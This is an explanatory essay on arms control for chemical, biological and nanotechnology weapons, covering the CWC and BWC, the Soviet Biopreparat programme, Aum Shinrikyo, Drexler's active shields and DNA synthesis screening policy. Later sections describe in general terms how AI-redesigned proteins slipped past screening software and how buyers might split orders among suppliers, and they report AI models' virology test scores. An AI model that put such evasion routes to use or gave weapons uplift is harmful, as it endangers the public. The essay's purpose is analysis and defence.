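Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in September 2017. Six months later, someone tried to kill a former Russian spy in the English city of Salisbury with a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed by Soviet chemists. The attack led to the death of a local woman, Dawn Sturgess. The UK government's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* blamed Russian operatives and added that the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned with a similar agent in 2020 and "highly likely" killed with another toxin in 2024. Russia denies involvement. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over the attacks, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026).

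An inspection system built to find military stockpiles has little chance of detecting preparations for a murder, which takes very little poison. The CWC is probably much better at preventing chemical warfare than chemical assassination. Members have also tested its limits in war. The treaty allows police to use riot control agents but bans their use as a method of warfare, and Britain says Russian troops are using them in Ukraine.

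The OPCW is also short of money. In November 2026 its head, Sabrina Dallafior, said members had failed to pay about 20 million euros, a quarter of the year's budget, and that she had asked all departments to pause operational work from 1 December. The Russian state news agency TASS reported her remarks in *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026).

### A treaty without inspectors

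The Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, making, acquiring or keeping germs and toxins of types or in amounts that have no peaceful justification. It also bans the means to deliver them as weapons. It allows protective research, such as work on vaccines.

The treaty has no inspectorate because the Soviet government refused to admit foreign inspectors and the United States did not insist. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive programme in 1969, so the United States had less reason to press for inspections. His advisers thought that nuclear weapons were a better deterrent and that cheap germ weapons would mainly help poorer enemies. In terms of the earlier games, American officials believed that they would lose little if they held back and a rival cheated.

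The Soviet government broke the ban on biological weapons. Fidler (2004) notes in *International Law and Weapons of Mass Destruction* that the superpowers had reached opposite conclusions about how useful these weapons were, and that the Soviet Union accelerated its programme as the United States ended its own. From about 1973, much of the Soviet work went on in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that officially made medicines and vaccines. Estimates of the whole programme's peak workforce range from about 30,000 to more than 60,000 people. They worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases, and built factories that could have produced anthrax by the tonne in wartime.

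In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, found that explanation plausible in the 1980s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, he and his colleagues went to the city and mapped where the victims had been. In 1994 they reported that most had lived or worked in a narrow strip running downwind from the laboratory, and that livestock had died farther along the same line.

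Other governments could not get into the laboratory to check after the leak, so the programme was not exposed until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the network. American and British officials then pressed Soviet leaders in private, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, acknowledged that the programme had existed. Russia agreed that year to let the Americans and British visit its sites, but the arrangement broke down in the mid-1990s before they had seen the main military laboratories.

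### Whether fear drove the Soviet programme

Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were hiding a programme of their own. He changed his mind in December 1991, when he toured the old American sites and found them abandoned or converted to other work. Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former diplomat, has suggested that the FBI used a double agent to feed Moscow false reports of secret American weapons work, which may have encouraged the Soviet belief.

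This was an unusual security dilemma. The United States had ended its biological weapons programme, but the BWC gave it no way to prove this. Daase and Kuhn (2025), in *The Foundations of Arms Control*, explain that arms agreements often include transparency measures to reduce this kind of uncertainty. If inspectors had visited the American sites in 1975, Soviet leaders would have had less reason to fear a hidden programme.

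Fear is probably only part of the explanation. Soviet biologists had lobbied for money to apply new genetic methods to weapons, and a large secret organisation has its own reasons to keep going. If Soviet leaders saw the weapons as useful, knowing that the Americans had none might have made them more confident about cheating. In that case the rivalry was a prisoner's dilemma, not a stag hunt. Alibek's account fits the stag hunt, at least for the scientists, but he did not help decide to start the programme.

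### Why biology is harder to inspect

Nuclear inspectors can track uranium as auditors track cash because nobody can grow more of it. Inspectors can learn very little from a missing quantity of germs, because a country could give up every culture it had declared, keep one vial and regrow its stock in a short time.

The buildings reveal little more, because a weapons programme can fit in a few rooms and the same tanks can grow bacteria for vaccines, food or weapons. Drug companies also fear inspections, since their strains and methods may be their most valuable secrets and a single sample could expose them to a competitor.

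Defensive research causes the most difficulty. Scientists need the germ to test a vaccine or a detector, and they may want to build part of a weapon to find out how bad an attack could be. In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had secretly built a small germ factory from commercial parts and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb. Officials called both projects defensive, though a similar Soviet project would have alarmed them.

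Suppose 10,000 laboratories and plants have equipment that could make chemical or biological weapons, and five of them are doing so. Inspections raise the alarm at 90 percent of the weapons sites and, by mistake, at 2 percent of the innocent ones. Inspecting every site would then produce about 200 false alarms and four or five real ones, so only about 2 percent of accusations would be correct. For half of them to be correct, the false alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 2,200. The Acheson–Lilienthal report avoided this problem with uranium by proposing that any mine outside the control of an international authority be a violation in itself, a rule that could not be applied to fermentation tanks.

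### The failed protocol and the talks of 2026

In 1995 BWC members began negotiating a protocol to add checks to the treaty. By the spring of 2001 the chairman had produced a draft of about 200 pages. Under it, governments would have declared their most relevant laboratories and factories, inspectors would have visited some of these at random, and members could have asked for an investigation of a suspected violation.

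The United States rejected the draft that July and said that no rewording could save it. It argued that the visits would not have caught a determined cheat but would have put biodefence work and company secrets at risk. Supporters answered that declarations and visits would at least have made cheating more expensive and harder to hide. The arithmetic above supports the American argument about detection if inspectors rely on random visits alone. But an inspectorate can combine visits with intelligence, trade records and information from defectors, and Pasechnik's information would have been far more useful to an organisation with the right to inspect.

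Members did not resume serious work on verification until 2022, when they set up a working group on strengthening the treaty. The group decides by consensus. After its ninth session, in August 2026, officials calculated that delegates had agreed, at least informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft report, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). But all agreement is provisional until the whole text is finished, and on the first day delegations refused to formally confirm some passages they had already accepted in private.

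Two of the remaining disputes, over verification and exports, go back decades. The United States questioned wording on whether future verification arrangements could be "legally-binding". NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) describes the dispute over exports. Some members want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to keep the right to refuse a sale that might help a weapons programme. Iran and Russia have raised the broadest objections to the report.

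The last session is due on 7–11 December 2026, ahead of a review conference in 2027. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian diplomat who chaired the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". On verification, the draft would set up another working group to discuss what could be checked and how, so even an agreement would not provide for inspectors.

Members have no trusted way to settle an accusation. In 2022 Russia claimed that the United States was running a biological weapons programme in Ukraine and asked the Security Council to investigate, but only Russia and China voted in favour. Daase and Kuhn call the allegations unfounded, and no good evidence for them has appeared, but there was no standing inspectorate that could visit the laboratories and report what it found.

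### What Aum Shinrikyo managed to do

Treaties bind governments, and EUNPDC eLearning's *Current challenges posed by chemical weapons* notes that the CWC does not specifically address terrorism, although it requires members to outlaw chemical weapons within their borders. The best-documented private programme belonged to Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious group with thousands of followers, several trained scientists and, by some estimates, about a billion dollars.

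Aum tried biological weapons first. In the early 1990s its members several times released what they hoped was botulinum toxin or anthrax in and around Tokyo, and nobody is known to have become ill. The anthrax later proved to be a harmless strain used in animal vaccines.

The group had more success with sarin. It killed eight people in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994 and 13 on the Tokyo subway in March 1995, when thousands more sought treatment. Both attacks still fell far short of the group's aims. Aum had built a plant to make sarin by the tonne, but it never worked properly. For the subway attack, the group used a small, impure batch made in a hurry because it expected a police raid.

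One explanation for these failures is a lack of tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by practice and cannot fully write down. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studied several state programmes as well as Aum, argues that published methods often fail in new hands and that success depends on experienced teams who can work out what went wrong. The Soviet programme supports her argument, since it needed thousands of specialists and many years. The 2001 anthrax attack in the United States also supports it. Anonymous letters containing anthrax killed five people, and the FBI concluded that the sender was an army scientist who had worked on anthrax for decades. He died before trial, and some scientists still doubt the finding.

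A second explanation is poor organisation. Richard Danzig and his colleagues interviewed imprisoned Aum members for a 2011 study and found that the group's strict hierarchy made it easy to start and fund the programmes but distorted the work. Leaders chose people for loyalty, and nobody wanted to tell the guru, Shoko Asahara, that a project was failing.

The third is luck. If each attempt had a one in ten chance of causing mass casualties, a group that made nine attempts would still have about a 39 percent chance of failing every time, so a run of failures is weak evidence that the task was beyond Aum. Repeated attempts with the same harmless strain are even weaker evidence.

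A lack of hands-on skill, bad management and luck probably all contributed, but they are not equally reassuring. If skill was the barrier, it protects us only while skill stays scarce, and it weakens as companies sell more of the difficult steps as kits or services. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is one attempt to restore a barrier. If the problem was bad management, a less fanatical group with the same money might have succeeded. If it was luck, the record offers almost no reassurance. The same leaders ran both of Aum's programmes, yet chemical weapons were clearly easier for the group than biological ones, which fits the skill explanation best.

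### Why states gave these weapons up

The simplest explanation for the bans is that the weapons were not very useful. Gas killed about 90,000 soldiers in the First World War, roughly 1 percent of military deaths. It drifts with the wind, and trained soldiers can protect themselves with masks. Germs act slowly and may infect the attacker's own side. The United States and Britain gave up biological weapons before the treaty existed, and both could rely on nuclear weapons instead. The timing is strong evidence that low military value mattered more than law, at least for those two countries.

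Low military value does not fully explain the bans. Iraq used chemical weapons heavily against poorly protected Iranian troops in the 1980s, and they helped it stop offensives and retake ground. The Soviet Union valued biological weapons enough to employ tens of thousands of people on them. Governments would also hardly have needed a treaty to give up weapons of little use, because armies often drop such weapons without outlawing them.

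The political scientist Richard Price has argued that the stigma on chemical weapons itself influences governments. Governments that use these weapons usually deny it, as Assad's did, but they seldom deny using artillery. These denials are some evidence of a taboo, although a government would also deny an attack to avoid sanctions. Iraq received little punishment at the time for using gas, so the taboo was weak when powerful countries had other priorities.

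Law seems to have mattered most for countries that were neither determined to keep these weapons nor uninterested in them. India had denied having chemical weapons, then declared a stockpile when the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force and destroyed it. CBW Events credits the Biological Weapons Convention with a major part in keeping biological weapons from becoming widespread, even though the treaty has no inspections. That is plausible, but the treaty's effect is hard to separate from the fact that few governments wanted biological weapons.

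Comparing the two treaties does not settle how much difference inspectors make, because the largest known violation of the BWC took place during the Cold War and the CWC came into force only after the Cold War ended. Soviet chemists were also secretly developing the Novichok agents while their government negotiated the chemical ban.

If the bans held because chemical and biological weapons had little military value, the same reason would not restrain governments from acquiring a weapon that promised a decisive advantage. The governments that gave up chemical and biological weapons kept their nuclear weapons. Biological weapons could also become more attractive if an attacker learned to control them or to protect its own population. Defences make weapons less attractive. Masks made gas less useful against armies, and good vaccines and detectors could do the same for some germs. If this explanation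 is right, building defences first also makes a ban easier to agree on.

A taboo could restrain even a useful weapon, but probably only if it formed before armed forces came to depend on the weapon. There is a strong stigma against using nuclear weapons, but a much weaker one against possessing them.

A legal ban on a useful weapon would need far better inspection than the BWC has had. The United States could accept an unverifiable treaty in 1972 because it believed Soviet cheating would do it little harm. If cheating could decide a war, each side would insist on inspecting everything the other had, while also having more of its own to hide.

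## Molecular nanotechnology and the plan to build defences first

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), Eric Drexler set out a plan for building defences against a dangerous technology, molecular nanotechnology, before it could spread. This technology would use machines that build things by placing individual molecules and that could also copy themselves. Nobody has made such machines, so nobody has tried the plan. It is still worth studying because Drexler spelled out steps that later writers, including Bostrom, compressed into a sentence or two.

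### Building with molecules

Ordinary manufacturing handles atoms in bulk. Drexler pointed out that even the tiny transistors of the 1980s each contained trillions of atoms. Living cells work much more precisely. A ribosome, one of the cell's molecular machines, reads instructions from a strand of RNA and joins amino acids in the right order to make a protein. Drexler expected engineers to design new proteins, use them as parts for tiny tools, and use those tools to make machines from tougher materials. The result would be an assembler, a programmable machine that could build almost any stable structure, including another assembler.

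The ability to copy themselves makes assemblers both powerful and dangerous. If one assembler and all its copies each made a new copy every 15 minutes, and had enough energy and raw material, there would be more than a billion after seven and a half hours. Drexler warned that tough artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and reduce the biosphere to dust within days. This became known as the "grey goo" problem.

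### Why one side might suddenly pull ahead

Drexler expected the leading power to gain a temporary but overwhelming military advantage. Engineers could design and simulate weapons long before anyone could build them, so the designs would be ready when the first assembler worked. Assemblers could then copy themselves and quickly form an arms industry. AI might also automate engineering. Drexler imagined systems that could do a million years of human engineering in one year.

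That last figure is the least convincing, because engineers also learn by building things and watching them fail, and software cannot speed up every test. The effect of copying is easier to work out. Suppose two rivals each start with a kilogram of assemblers that double every 15 minutes, and each has enough raw material to reach a million tonnes. If one starts an hour late, it has a sixteenth as much equipment as the other for most of the build-up, and catches up about eight and a half hours after the leader started. If it starts a day late, the leader finishes arming more than 16 hours before the follower begins. The leader has a reason to act quickly, because its enormous advantage soon disappears.

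### The alternatives Drexler rejected

Drexler considered several simpler policies and thought none of them would work.

| Policy | Why he thought it would fail |
|---|---|
| One country or alliance bans the research | A more repressive state would take the lead |
| A worldwide ban | Ordinary biochemistry and computing lead to the technology in small steps, and inspectors could not find microscopic machines or software |
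| Enforcing a ban by conquest | The conqueror would have to occupy nuclear-armed countries and then watch the whole world indefinitely |
| A secret national programme | Rivals would find out and might attack while they still could |
| A balance of power | A lag of a single day could be fatal |

He thought developing the technology jointly with the Soviet bloc was more practical than it sounded, since verifying a ban would require equally close contact between laboratories. But joint development might leave both sides with fearsome weapons and no defence against them. He compared this to two equally matched gunmen with weapons drawn, each of whom would gain by shooting first.

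### The plan

Drexler's own strategy combined parts of these policies:

1. The democracies keep a lead comfortable enough that they can proceed with caution and do not panic.
2. Researchers do dangerous work in sealed laboratories, and governments keep the details of the first assemblers secret.
3. The public gets only limited assemblers, which make approved products but cannot copy themselves.
4. The leading countries use the time this buys to build "active shields" before dangerous replicators can spread.

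*Unbounding the Future*, a 1991 book by Drexler and two co-authors, explains why a laboratory at this scale might be easy to seal. A wall one centimetre thick around a device a thousandth of a millimetre across is like a wall kilometres thick around a person. Researchers could build anything inside, even something deliberately dangerous, because only information could get out. The Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation that Drexler co-founded and later left, has put the book online.

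However, a weapon's design is also information. Once someone has tested a weapon inside the laboratory, safety depends on nobody outside having an assembler that can build it. Drexler and his co-authors accepted that someone would eventually get around the rules. They wrote that the rules were mainly meant to allow time for building protective systems, which would be "by far the greatest challenge".

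An active shield is an automated system that protects without threatening anyone. One of Drexler's examples was a defence in space that would fire only at massive flights of missiles, whichever side had launched them. No general would command it from day to day, so it would protect both sides. It would stop a large first strike but let through a small retaliation, which would make it less alarming than ordinary missile defence. An attacker could try to evade it by launching missiles in small groups, but would then lose surprise. Against replicators, the shield would work more like an immune system, finding and destroying dangerous machines before they multiplied.

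Drexler thought such shields could succeed because defenders would fight on home ground, with prepared positions and stockpiles, while an attacker would have only what it could gather in secret. These are real advantages, but immune systems sometimes lose to new diseases, and the world might not survive one failure against a fast replicator.

His argument also assumes that the leading power has already stopped its rivals from catching up, so the shield never has to withstand an attack backed by the resources of half a continent. This is hard to reconcile with his advice to avoid threatening any government's control over its own territory, because a country can hardly stop a rival's laboratories from catching up without interfering inside the rival's borders.

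To reassure the Soviet Union, Drexler wanted the institutions in charge to be as open as possible. Other countries could inspect key designs and production steps, and the democracies could invite the Soviets to take part. But he thought the plan could probably go ahead without them, because the Soviets would see no advantage in attacking a strong group of countries that did not threaten them.

### Gubrud's objection

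Mark Gubrud, of the University of Maryland's physics department, doubted that any country would get a decisive lead in molecular nanotechnology. In *Nanotechnology and International Security* (1997), he noted that the relevant research was already under way around the world. He argued that developing the technology a few years early would cost a great deal, while others could follow soon after for much less. Nuclear weapons would deter the leader from attacking in the meantime. He therefore expected several rivals to get the technology at about the same time.

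Gubrud argued that a confrontation between roughly equal powers would be unstable. An arms race is unstable if pulling ahead quickly brings a large advantage, and he thought self-replication guaranteed this, because a country would fall behind by another factor of two with each generation of replicators it missed. A crisis is unstable if moving first brings a large advantage, and he thought the danger of this was greatest at sea and in space, where the two sides' forces would mingle.

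Suppose each side has a fleet of small weapons spread over 3,000 kilometres of space, and one side attacks everywhere at once. A warning takes at least a hundredth of a second to travel from one end of the victim's fleet to the other. If the attacking weapons need a second to hit their nearest targets, the whole fleet can fire back in time. But most of the fleet will be destroyed before the warning arrives if they need only a thousandth of a second. As each side adds weapons, the distance between opposing weapons shrinks, so surprise becomes more valuable.

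Gubrud thought that some defences could add to the danger. Deep shelters and cheap interceptors, together with weapons that could disarm a nuclear rival, might make a nuclear war look winnable, which would give rivals a strong reason to arm. He did not discuss active shields by name, but such an immune system of tiny machines would probably alarm rivals in the same way, since machines that could find and destroy replicators in another country could perhaps also destroy its ordinary weapons. Countries that had fallen behind might respond by building more nuclear warheads, and Gubrud thought nanotechnology could eventually let them build millions.

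Trade might also restrain countries less. *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology* (2005), from the technology-ethics institute IEET, warned that advanced nanotechnology threatened both nuclear deterrence and the trade that makes countries depend on each other.

Drexler and Gubrud agreed that a balance between equals would be dangerous. Drexler concluded that the democracies had to stay ahead, while Gubrud wanted countries to agree on limits before a confrontation began. He argued that treaty partners could verify a promise not to mass-produce arms if they let each other monitor their territory.

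By Gubrud's own estimates, inspecting stockpiles would give little warning. He thought a full build-up might take as little as a day, so a country with no stockpile could have one a day after an inspection. He also suggested limiting the factories themselves, which would give more warning. But he expected any weak agreement to collapse in a serious crisis, and thought countries would ultimately need a single international security system.

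### Shields run by many parties

Under Drexler's plan, the leading power controls the shield. Foresight Institute's *Defend Against Physical Threats*, a more recent book chapter, instead proposes "multipolar active shields". Several powers would each run part of the system, and the parts would monitor one another. If one part went rogue, the others would have enough combined force to stop it. Sensors would encrypt what they recorded and reveal it only under conditions everyone had agreed on, much as a bomb-sniffing dog reacts to explosives but reveals nothing else about a bag.

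The chapter admits that this does not solve Gubrud's problem. All the powers would have to switch on their parts at the same time, and each would fear that another might go first. The chapter offers "no simple answer" to this. It also warns that a shield might itself be a permanent military takeover, but argues that powerful governments will build something worse if nobody tries.

The chapter's example of a system with built-in limits is ThinThread, a surveillance prototype developed by William Binney, a senior official at the US National Security Agency. It kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause. The example is not encouraging, because the agency cancelled ThinThread and eventually adopted a system without those protections. The chapter also acknowledges that a government able to build a self-limiting shield can build one without limits.

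### From accidents to deliberate arms

In 2000 the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas calculated how fast runaway replicators could consume the biosphere. Replicators give off heat, so faster ones would be easier to detect. He estimated that replicators slow enough to warm the planet by only about 4°C would take about 20 months. This suggests that a watchful defender would have time to respond, but only if defences already existed.

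*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) reports Freitas's conclusion that countermeasures were feasible but would take significant effort. Freitas also called for an immediate international moratorium on artificial replicators that could forage for themselves. Joy still thought any such shield would be too dangerous to deploy.

By then Drexler no longer thought that manufacturing needed tiny self-copying machines. Molecular tools could instead work inside a desktop factory that used specially prepared chemicals. Freitas and Merkle quote the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, which listed five abilities that a grey goo machine would need to combine in one small package:

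- moving around;
- protecting itself from its surroundings;
- carrying and following a complete set of instructions;
- turning whatever it found into usable material;
- building copies.

The tools in a factory would only need to be able to build, and would stop working if removed from it. Engineers would therefore not create grey goo by accident. Someone might still create it on purpose, so *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* recommends putting an immune system in place first.

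In 2004 Chris Phoenix and Drexler wrote that governments should prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine. But they considered other weapons a greater problem, because these would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment. They now saw the danger mainly as a problem of military competition and arms control. Open Philanthropy (2015), a grant-maker, reported that Drexler still distinguished the manufacturing described in his first book from the factories described in his later technical work.

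Factories would reduce the risk of accidents, but they could still make an arms race very fast. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) expected a 10-kilogram factory to make 10 kilograms of products in hours or less. Starting from one such factory, if each factory could make another every five hours, there could be a million tonnes of factories in under six days. The change of view also weakens the case for active shields. Drexler had expected the shields to face attackers who had only what they could gather in secret, but a government can arm openly with the resources of a whole country.

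Drexler also complained that fear of grey goo had distorted research policy. In his account, the organisers of the US government's National Nanotechnology Initiative, launched in 2001, avoided molecular manufacturing and spent nothing on it. If he is right, the warning about grey goo probably discouraged the research that a defence would need.

### A leader that others trust

The plan to build defences first has never been tried, so there is no success rate to judge it by. Its steps fit together if one side is clearly ahead, other countries trust that side, and a shield is feasible. Drexler's argument only partly supports each of these assumptions.

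In 1986 he treated the democracies as a single leading force. Five years later, in the Foresight Institute's *Policy and Prospects*, a chapter of *Unbounding the Future*, he and his co-authors imagined a race in which Japan was ahead, Europe watched with hostility and the United States was trying to catch up. The scenario suggests that even democracies may not trust one another with a decisive weapon.

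The American nuclear monopoly after 1945 is the closest historical parallel. The United States had a clear lead, but the Soviet Union did not trust it, and it did not use force to stop the Soviet programme. This fits Gubrud's view that a democracy would be reluctant to turn a temporary lead into permanent control.

Whether a shield could work is harder to judge, because even the basic technology is uncertain. In 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council reviewed Drexler's technical work and, according to Drexler, found that properties such as error rates and speed could be "calculated in theory, but not predicted with confidence". If that is right, engineers cannot yet predict whether defensive machines would beat offensive ones.

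This uncertainty is more serious because a government following Drexler's plan would have to secure its lead before anyone knew whether a shield was possible. If a shield then proved impossible, the government would have alarmed its rivals and perhaps started a race without gaining the protection that was supposed to justify doing so.

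## Engineered pandemics: slowing access and preparing defences

Viruses already exist, unlike Drexler's machines, and since 2002 scientists have been able to make some of them from synthetic DNA. Governments, companies and charities are therefore trying to build defences before many people can start a pandemic on purpose.

Much of this work fits a plan by Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In testimony to the US House of Representatives, Esvelt (2021) said that nobody was known to have a credible pandemic weapon, but that thousands of people were likely to get one in the near future. *Delay, Detect, Defend* (Esvelt, 2022) divides the response into three parts.

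| Part | Aim | Main measures |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Keep dangerous knowledge and materials from people who would misuse them | Not identifying viruses that could cause a pandemic, screening orders for DNA, making institutions liable for catastrophes |
| Detect | Notice any spreading germ early, even an unknown one | Reading the genetic material in sewage and air at travel hubs |
| Defend | Prevent most infections, whatever the germ | Better masks for essential workers, rapid tests, germ-killing lights indoors |

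Esvelt estimated that perhaps 30,000 people with doctorates could follow the simplest published instructions for making a virus. He believed they lacked knowledge of a virus that would cause a new pandemic. The threat of punishment can deter states and some extremists, but not the few people who want mass death for its own sake. Slowing access therefore only postpones the danger, which ends when defences are good enough to make an attack fail.

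The figure of 30,000 is rough. It also assumes that good instructions can replace most of the hands-on skill whose absence may have held back Aum Shinrikyo. If they can't, fewer people are capable of an attack, and delaying access gains more time than Esvelt expects.

### How companies screen orders

Customers order synthetic DNA by sending a company the sequence they want made. Companies that screen orders start by comparing the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. If they find a match, they look into the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order. Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, describes these checks in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*.

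Estimates of how much DNA synthesis screening takes place depend on whether one counts market share or suppliers. Esvelt wrote in 2022 that members of an industry group that screens orders supplied about 80 percent of the world market. But *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that outsiders can identify screening at only a small fraction of more than 700 known suppliers. Both can be true, because a few large companies make most of the DNA. The supplier count is more worrying, since a buyer with bad intentions can choose a small supplier that may not screen. About 34 percent of suppliers are in China, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*.

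Sentinel Bio, a charity that funds this work, wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) add the goal of having 90 percent of suppliers recognise dangerous orders in realistic tests.

Suppliers need to report suspicious orders as well as refuse them. Suppose each supplier has an independent 90 percent chance of catching a dangerous order. A buyer who can try another supplier after each refusal has a better than even chance of success within seven attempts. If the first refusal always led the police to the buyer, the chance would stay at 10 percent.

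RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* points out that screening costs suppliers money and some sales, while everyone shares the benefit. This leaves suppliers in something like a prisoner's dilemma, where each gains by skipping the checks. Unlike rival states, suppliers answer to governments that can change these incentives, and some have asked for regulation. In June 2026 the heads of several leading AI companies joined scientists in asking Congress to make screening compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

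### The rules at the end of 2026

The US government first issued voluntary guidance in 2010, according to Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The evolution of the United States nucleic acid screening policies*. On 5 November 2026 the White House published a policy with penalties. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that life scientists with federal funding will have to buy from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must:

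- screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides, the "letters" of the genetic code, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified;
- check its customers and report suspicious orders;
- keep records for at least eight years.

The policy also covers benchtop synthesizers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. New ones must normally block any job that a verified screening system has not authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years.

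The policy takes full effect in October 2027. According to *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*, an earlier framework would have lowered the screening threshold from 200 nucleotides to 50 in October 2026. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that earlier framework. The new policy delays the lower threshold by about a year but adds independent testing and stronger penalties.

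The rules don't cover privately funded buyers, who carry out an estimated 25 percent of American research on human pathogens. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (Wang, 2026) relays other criticisms from a report in *Science*. Esvelt noted that a buyer could divide an order among several suppliers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that the policy doesn't cover synthesizers already in laboratories, or ways of altering DNA that don't start with an order. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to private buyers.

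Britain has had only guidance since 2024, but its ministers were considering a law in August, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission has proposed a Biotech Act that would replace "divergent or absent national rules" with common ones. These would include screening and reporting duties for high-risk products and benchtop synthesizers, according to White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*. Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported that full negotiations had not begun in June, and CFG's *Emerging biotech atlas part two* still described the Act as a proposal in August.

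Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggest that US rules may lead foreign suppliers to adopt screening to keep their access to the US market. That seems likely for large exporters, but a small company with only local customers does not have this incentive.

### Sequences designed with AI

Most screening software looks for resemblance to known threats, but AI design tools can rewrite a protein's sequence while keeping its shape, and so perhaps its harmful effect. In October 2025 a team led by Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft reported in Science that four screening programs missed many proteins altered in this way. Working only on computers, the team had generated more than 70,000 altered versions of 72 harmful proteins. The researchers warned the programs' developers before publishing. After updates, the programs caught an average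 of about 97 percent of the versions most likely to still work.

Nobody made the proteins for that study, so it doesn't show how many would have been dangerous. A toxin also can't spread from person to person, and redesigning a whole virus is much harder than redesigning one protein. But a 3 percent gap is still a weakness, because a designer can produce thousands of versions.

The screening software will need repeated updates as AI improves. Monrad and colleagues cite pre-release tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in warning that many current screening procedures may be inadequate without further patches. They also admit that screening may one day be less robust than they had hoped. NTI's *Innovation Enables Responsibility* describes a Google DeepMind prototype that puts a hidden mark in AI-designed proteins. The mark could help suppliers recognise designs from tools that add it, but someone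 could use an open-weight model that doesn't.

### Whether AI already helps novices

The best direct evidence is a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attempted tasks that together resembled the work of making a virus. About half could use AI models and the internet, while the rest could use only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6 percent of the internet-only group.

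Those percentages amount to four people out of 77 and five out of 76. Numbers this small are compatible with anything from AI cutting the completion rate by about three-quarters to nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6. A dramatic effect on individual tasks is therefore unlikely for those models, but a modest one remains possible.

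AI models had looked more capable in written tests. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about laboratory problems, OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 percent in 2025, while expert virologists averaged 22 percent on questions in their own specialities. The difference between the test and trial results fits the view that some skills have to be learned by hand. But the trial provides little evidence about trained scientists, the group that worries Esvelt most. Someone who already has the practical skills may need only good advice about why an experiment failed.

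No comparable laboratory trial of 2026 models has appeared, so evidence about them comes largely from developers' own reports. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its model Claude Mythos 5, without safeguards, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. This finding is a reason for concern about organised groups, but it does not cover novices.

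### Early warning

If cases double every five days, they double 20 times in 100 days, and one case becomes about a million. Detecting the outbreak 20 days earlier avoids four doublings, so the response begins with one-sixteenth as many cases. Slowing the spread has an even larger effect. The table shows the number of cases when the response begins, starting from a single case.

| Cases double every | Response after 100 days | Response after 80 days |
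|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 1,048,576 | 65,536 |
| 10 days | 1,024 | 256 |

Real outbreaks don't grow this steadily, because people change their behaviour and become immune. A deliberate attack could also start in many places at once. With a five-day doubling time, an attack that starts with 64 simultaneous cases is as far along as an outbreak that started with one case 30 days earlier, which more than offsets the benefit of detecting it 20 days sooner.

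Most monitoring looks for germs that health agencies already know about. Esvelt wants laboratories to read all the genetic material in sewage from airports and flag any sequence whose share is growing exponentially. This could catch an unknown virus, including one that spreads for years before anyone feels ill, as HIV did. GCSP's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), a follow-up that Esvelt co-wrote, calls this slow kind of pandemic "stealth" and a fast one "wildfire".

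A new virus is hard to detect in sewage because it makes up only a tiny share of the material. If its share rises in proportion to the number of people infected, detecting it 20 days earlier takes about 16 times as much sequencing. Esvelt estimated in 2022 that covering all 328 US ports of entry would cost less than $1 billion a year, and that a basic global network could cost only tens of millions.

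Existing systems are much smaller. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects wastewater from aircraft at several airports, and SecureBio, a nonprofit that Esvelt co-founded, sequences sewage from some American cities. The CDC's national wastewater system covers far more places but mostly tests for known germs. In its 2026 budget, the White House proposed cutting the system's funding from about $125 million to $25 million a year.

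### Vaccines in 100 days

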